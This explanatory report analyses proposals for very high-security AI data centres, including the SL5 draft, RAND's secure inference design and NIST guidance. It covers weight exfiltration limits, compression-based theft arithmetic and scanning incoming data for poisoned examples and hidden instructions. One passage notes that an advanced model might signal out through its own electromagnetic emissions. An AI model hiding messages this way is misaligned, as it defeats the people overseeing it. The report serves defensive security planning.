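An isolated network still has to take in training data and software, which can contain an attack. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, reached machines that were not connected to the internet. Under the SL5 draft, incoming data waits in a separate staging area while software scans it for poisoned training examples and hidden instructions, and people review whatever the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that today's scanners are not good enough to stop a sophisticated attacker, so this part of the design depends on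 research that may not succeed.

Traffic between sites passes through two encryptors in a row, made by different manufacturers. If one has a flaw or a back door, the other still protects the data. But the draft doesn't require the manufacturers to be in different countries, so one government might be able to give orders to both. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any number of encryptors can secure a long-distance link against a state.

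No two enclosures may have a direct network connection, so staff carry large transfers between them on encrypted disks. A courier who delivers one 2-terabyte disk a day moves as much data as a link running at 23 megabytes a second. But training one model across several sites usually requires constant exchanges, so the rule may make such training impossible.

### Shielded rooms and tamper-resistant chips

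The draft takes its building rules from the rooms where US intelligence agencies handle secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, and people enter through a pair of interlocking doors that admit one person at a time. The rules allow windows only where safety codes require them. They ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones. Guards have five minutes to respond to an alarm in a room where staff leave secrets in the open.

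The walls also block radio waves, because electronic equipment gives off faint signals that can reveal what it is processing. Racks that hold protected models get a second shield, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues want this shielding partly because an advanced model might learn to send messages by varying its own machine's emissions.

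The AI chips must protect themselves from the host. Each chip controls which parts of its memory the host may read, and even an administrator with root access cannot override this. The chips encrypt what they send one another and run only signed code. Signed code can still leak secrets if a hostile host runs individually harmless operations in a harmful order, so the chip or its software must also restrict which sequences can run. Data has to be unencrypted while a chip computes on it, so the chip should detect physical tampering and may respond by erasing its secrets.

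Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial chips do not yet meet these requirements. Chipmakers have to design such features in before they manufacture the first chip, so a developer has to ask for them years ahead. Buyers should test a sample from each delivery, inspect critical parts, for example with X-rays, and pass their security requirements on to their suppliers' suppliers.

The chips accept firmware only if the manufacturer has signed it, so a state with the manufacturer's key or cooperation could still compromise them. The facility therefore needs at least one barrier that works even if the chips are compromised.

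### How long it takes to copy a model

A limit on outgoing data is such a barrier. If the weights take up S bytes and the connection carries R bytes a second, copying them out takes

T = S / R.

Transferring 2 terabytes at 1 megabyte a second takes about 23 days. The speed limit has to be in hardware, such as a cable or device that cannot go faster, because an intruder with root access could change a software setting.

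RAND suggests a much stricter limit for SL4, under which total outgoing data is no more than about 5% of the size of the weights each year. For a 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 3.2 kilobytes a second, so a full copy would take 20 years.

A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights and repairing the model afterwards. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to about a sixteenth of its size, then retrained it on 1 billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of its original training data. Its accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by 1.6%. They think a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, but they did not test a recovered model.

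| Limit on outgoing data | Uncompressed | Compressed 16-fold | Compressed 160-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 35 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 5% of the weights a year | 20 years | 15 months | 46 days |

The delay gives the developer time to detect the theft. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance p of detecting it each day, so a thief who needs T days escapes detection with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. If p is 1%, a thief who copies the uncompressed weights at 1 megabyte a second has a 79% chance of finishing undetected. Under the annual limit, that chance is about 1% with 16-fold compression and 63% with 160-fold compression. RAND advised developers to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than their actual size, but the newer results suggest that ten is too low.

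The limit's main advantage is that it works however the attacker got in. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. But the limit covers only the connections it is applied to. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so the facility also has to keep storage devices from leaving the room.

Limiting outgoing data also restricts legitimate users, who share the same connection. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text service receives ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. At that rate, a limit of 100 gigabytes a year would serve about 9,000 people. A larger service could run many sites, each with its own copy of the model and its own limit, but an attacker inside 20 of them could take a different twentieth of the weights from each and have the whole model within a year.

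Developers can make better use of the limit by sending less. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning from its replies, or sending out only a plan for a weaker model outside the enclosure to carry out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes a similar arrangement, in which the strongest model only answers short questions from a weaker one that writes the full text. Replies also compress well, generally better than weights do. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to normal use.

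### What the limit cannot protect

The fund's signing key is only 32 bytes long, so even under the strict limit of 3.2 kilobytes a second, an attacker could send it out in a hundredth of a second.

The same problem affects the research ideas that make models better. In *Security*, a 2025 talk, Thiergart said that such a secret can be a few lines of code, which makes it much harder to protect than weights. It can leak without crossing a network, because a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen may be enough, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. A rival can also train another model on the original model's ordinary replies, although Brown and colleagues note that such copies usually perform much worse.

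A limit on outgoing data doesn't protect the rules either. An attacker who changes the fund's limit from $50,000 to $500,000 adds one character to a file and sends nothing out. The facility has to rely on signed code and two-person approval to prevent this, and both depend on the people who hold the signing keys.

### RAND's secure inference data centres

A site that only runs finished models can be much simpler than one where researchers also develop them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents a design for the simpler kind of site, with SL5 as its target.

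The design divides the data centre into parts connected by data diodes, devices that let data through in only one direction. A diode can be an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A question and its answer need separate links, so an attacker who gets malicious data in through one diode cannot get anything out through it. The outgoing link can still carry stolen data, so it still needs a limit on volume.

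Engineers have used formal verification to prove mathematically that the protocols passing data between the parts behave as specified, though a proof cannot show that the specification is right. Such proofs are practical only for small, simple components, so the designers leave out every feature the site does not need.

Comer, who works at RAND, and Young had described similar choices in March in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026). They started from the losses a data centre must avoid instead of from a list of attacks, then removed every step and feature they could. Their data centre has fixed software, no networking, few people on site and tight restrictions on what staff may bring in. It is available only intermittently, and users have to tolerate delays. They concluded that adding controls to general-purpose equipment provides only limited security.

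Fixed software would help protect the fund's rules, since nobody could secretly change the $50,000 limit. But the firm could not easily raise the limit or fix a bug either. A wait of a few hours for an answer would be acceptable for an agent that pays invoices but not for one that trades shares. RAND acknowledges that these constraints rule out many uses and recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

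### Whether such a centre can be built today

RAND says such centres can be built today with proven technologies, while Thiergart and colleagues are aiming for 2028 or 2029 and list several unsolved problems. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because RAND's design gives up much of what makes the SL5 draft difficult. With fixed software and no research staff, RAND's site does not need a place for unreviewed experiments, and because it does no training, it does not have to exchange huge amounts of data with other sites.

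Some of the open problems remain, however. The centre still needs trustworthy staff and AI chips. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough, and they are unsure whether chips that meet their requirements will arrive in time. The centre also has to accept questions from outside, some of which may contain attacks on the model.

RAND recommends starting detailed design and building prototypes. This suggests that the components exist but nobody has yet shown the whole system working against a state, so "can be built today" is best read as a claim about the components.

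The centre also protects a model only after it arrives. If a state copied the weights or planted a back door during training, guarding the model afterwards would not undo the theft or sabotage. The centre is a sensible first step for a government that wants to use an existing model safely, but it does not replace a secure place to train one.

Developers have little time to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so a facility that opens in 2029 could be a year late.

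### Current standards and developers' promises

NIST published *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) as a draft in July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. The draft compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and offers basic recommendations. It covers only the computing environment, meaning how people and programs reach, manage, process and store data. It leaves the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a related project. An insider or a state is especially well placed to attack those parts, so a data centre could follow the whole draft and still be vulnerable to both.

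The draft also covers more ordinary concerns, including rules on patient confidentiality and consumer privacy, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a summary by the law firm Wiley.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026) examined the most widely used older standards and concluded that their designers did not have AI training in mind. For example, companies normally inspect traffic as it enters and leaves a network, but in a training cluster most traffic flows between the chips, at speeds that make inspection impractical. Long training runs also save regular checkpoints so that they can resume after a failure. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, and the standards give too little guidance on protecting it. The foundation recommends adding AI-specific requirements to NIST's catalogue of controls, as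 Thiergart and colleagues did.

Developers made only modest security commitments in 2025. Nevo reported that year that Google DeepMind planned only SL2, which is not meant to stop criminal groups, insiders or states, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI's policy did not commit the company to specific security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Anthropic's standard of May 2025 went further and included limits on outgoing data, but it was not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. Companies revise these policies often, so the 2025 commitments may no longer apply.

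Later that year, Anthropic described confidential inference as part of its effort to protect its models from increasingly capable attackers, including those in RAND's report. It was describing an aim and did not claim to have reached SL4 or SL5. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

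Outside assessments from the same period raised doubts about protection against states. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated from private conversations that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few starting on SL4 and some far behind. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy research institute IAPS, concluded that AI data centres were not on track to resist advanced states. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covered a report that reached the same conclusion and raised a supply problem that shielding cannot solve, since many replacement transformers and generators come from China, which could delay deliveries after sabotage.

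### Cost, speed and dependence on government

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. A developer has little reason to pay this alone, because it would bear only part of the harm from a theft and its competitors could spend the same amount on better models. Nevo therefore wants the US government to fund small pilot sites that run models but do not train them, and to build full-scale sites only after the pilots have worked.

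Another objection is that strict compartmentalisation slows research. Thiergart called this prohibitive in 2025, and warned that few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. Some of RAND's experts thought access to the weights had to be limited to a few dozen people at most, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

Supporters reply that a developer can prepare SL5 without using it yet. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to, and Nevo argues that having the option does not slow anyone down. That is true of developing the tools, but the option helps only if the company decides in time, because SL5 cannot undo a state's theft of the weights during those six months. Nevo suggests that the pilot sites could house models in an emergency if they turn out to be dangerous after training, which would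 shorten the delay.

Dependence on government is harder to avoid. Only the US government and its contractors can buy the strongest American encryptors, and the government has held back some of its technology for resisting physical tampering. Nevo also wants the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command to test the facilities with quarterly attacks, because commercial testers cannot imitate a state's methods. Relying on this help would give the US government detailed knowledge of the defences, which is a serious drawback for a developer or customer that also worries about that government. A company that refuses the help keeps its independence, but probably has to accept weaker vetting and less realistic tests.

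### The owner inside the walls

Under the SL5 draft, the organisation that owns the facility decides which models to protect, who may enter, which programs to sign and how much data may leave. The organisation's own chief security officer or site manager also certifies the building, and Thiergart and colleagues list the value of this self-certification as an open question.

The facility therefore protects the system from outsiders but leaves its lawful owner in control. If the fund's agent ran there, a foreign intelligence service would find it very hard to remove the $50,000 rule. But the developer's chief executive could order staff to sign a version without the rule, and the chips would accept it just as they accepted the old one. The facility's security would also make the change harder to discover, because nobody inside can carry a phone and the machines aren't connected to any outside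 network.

The SL5 draft does not give an outside auditor a veto over such a change. Under Nevo's plan, the government would own the large facilities and run them with private partners. The developer could then no longer change the agent's rules on its own, but the fund would have to trust the government.
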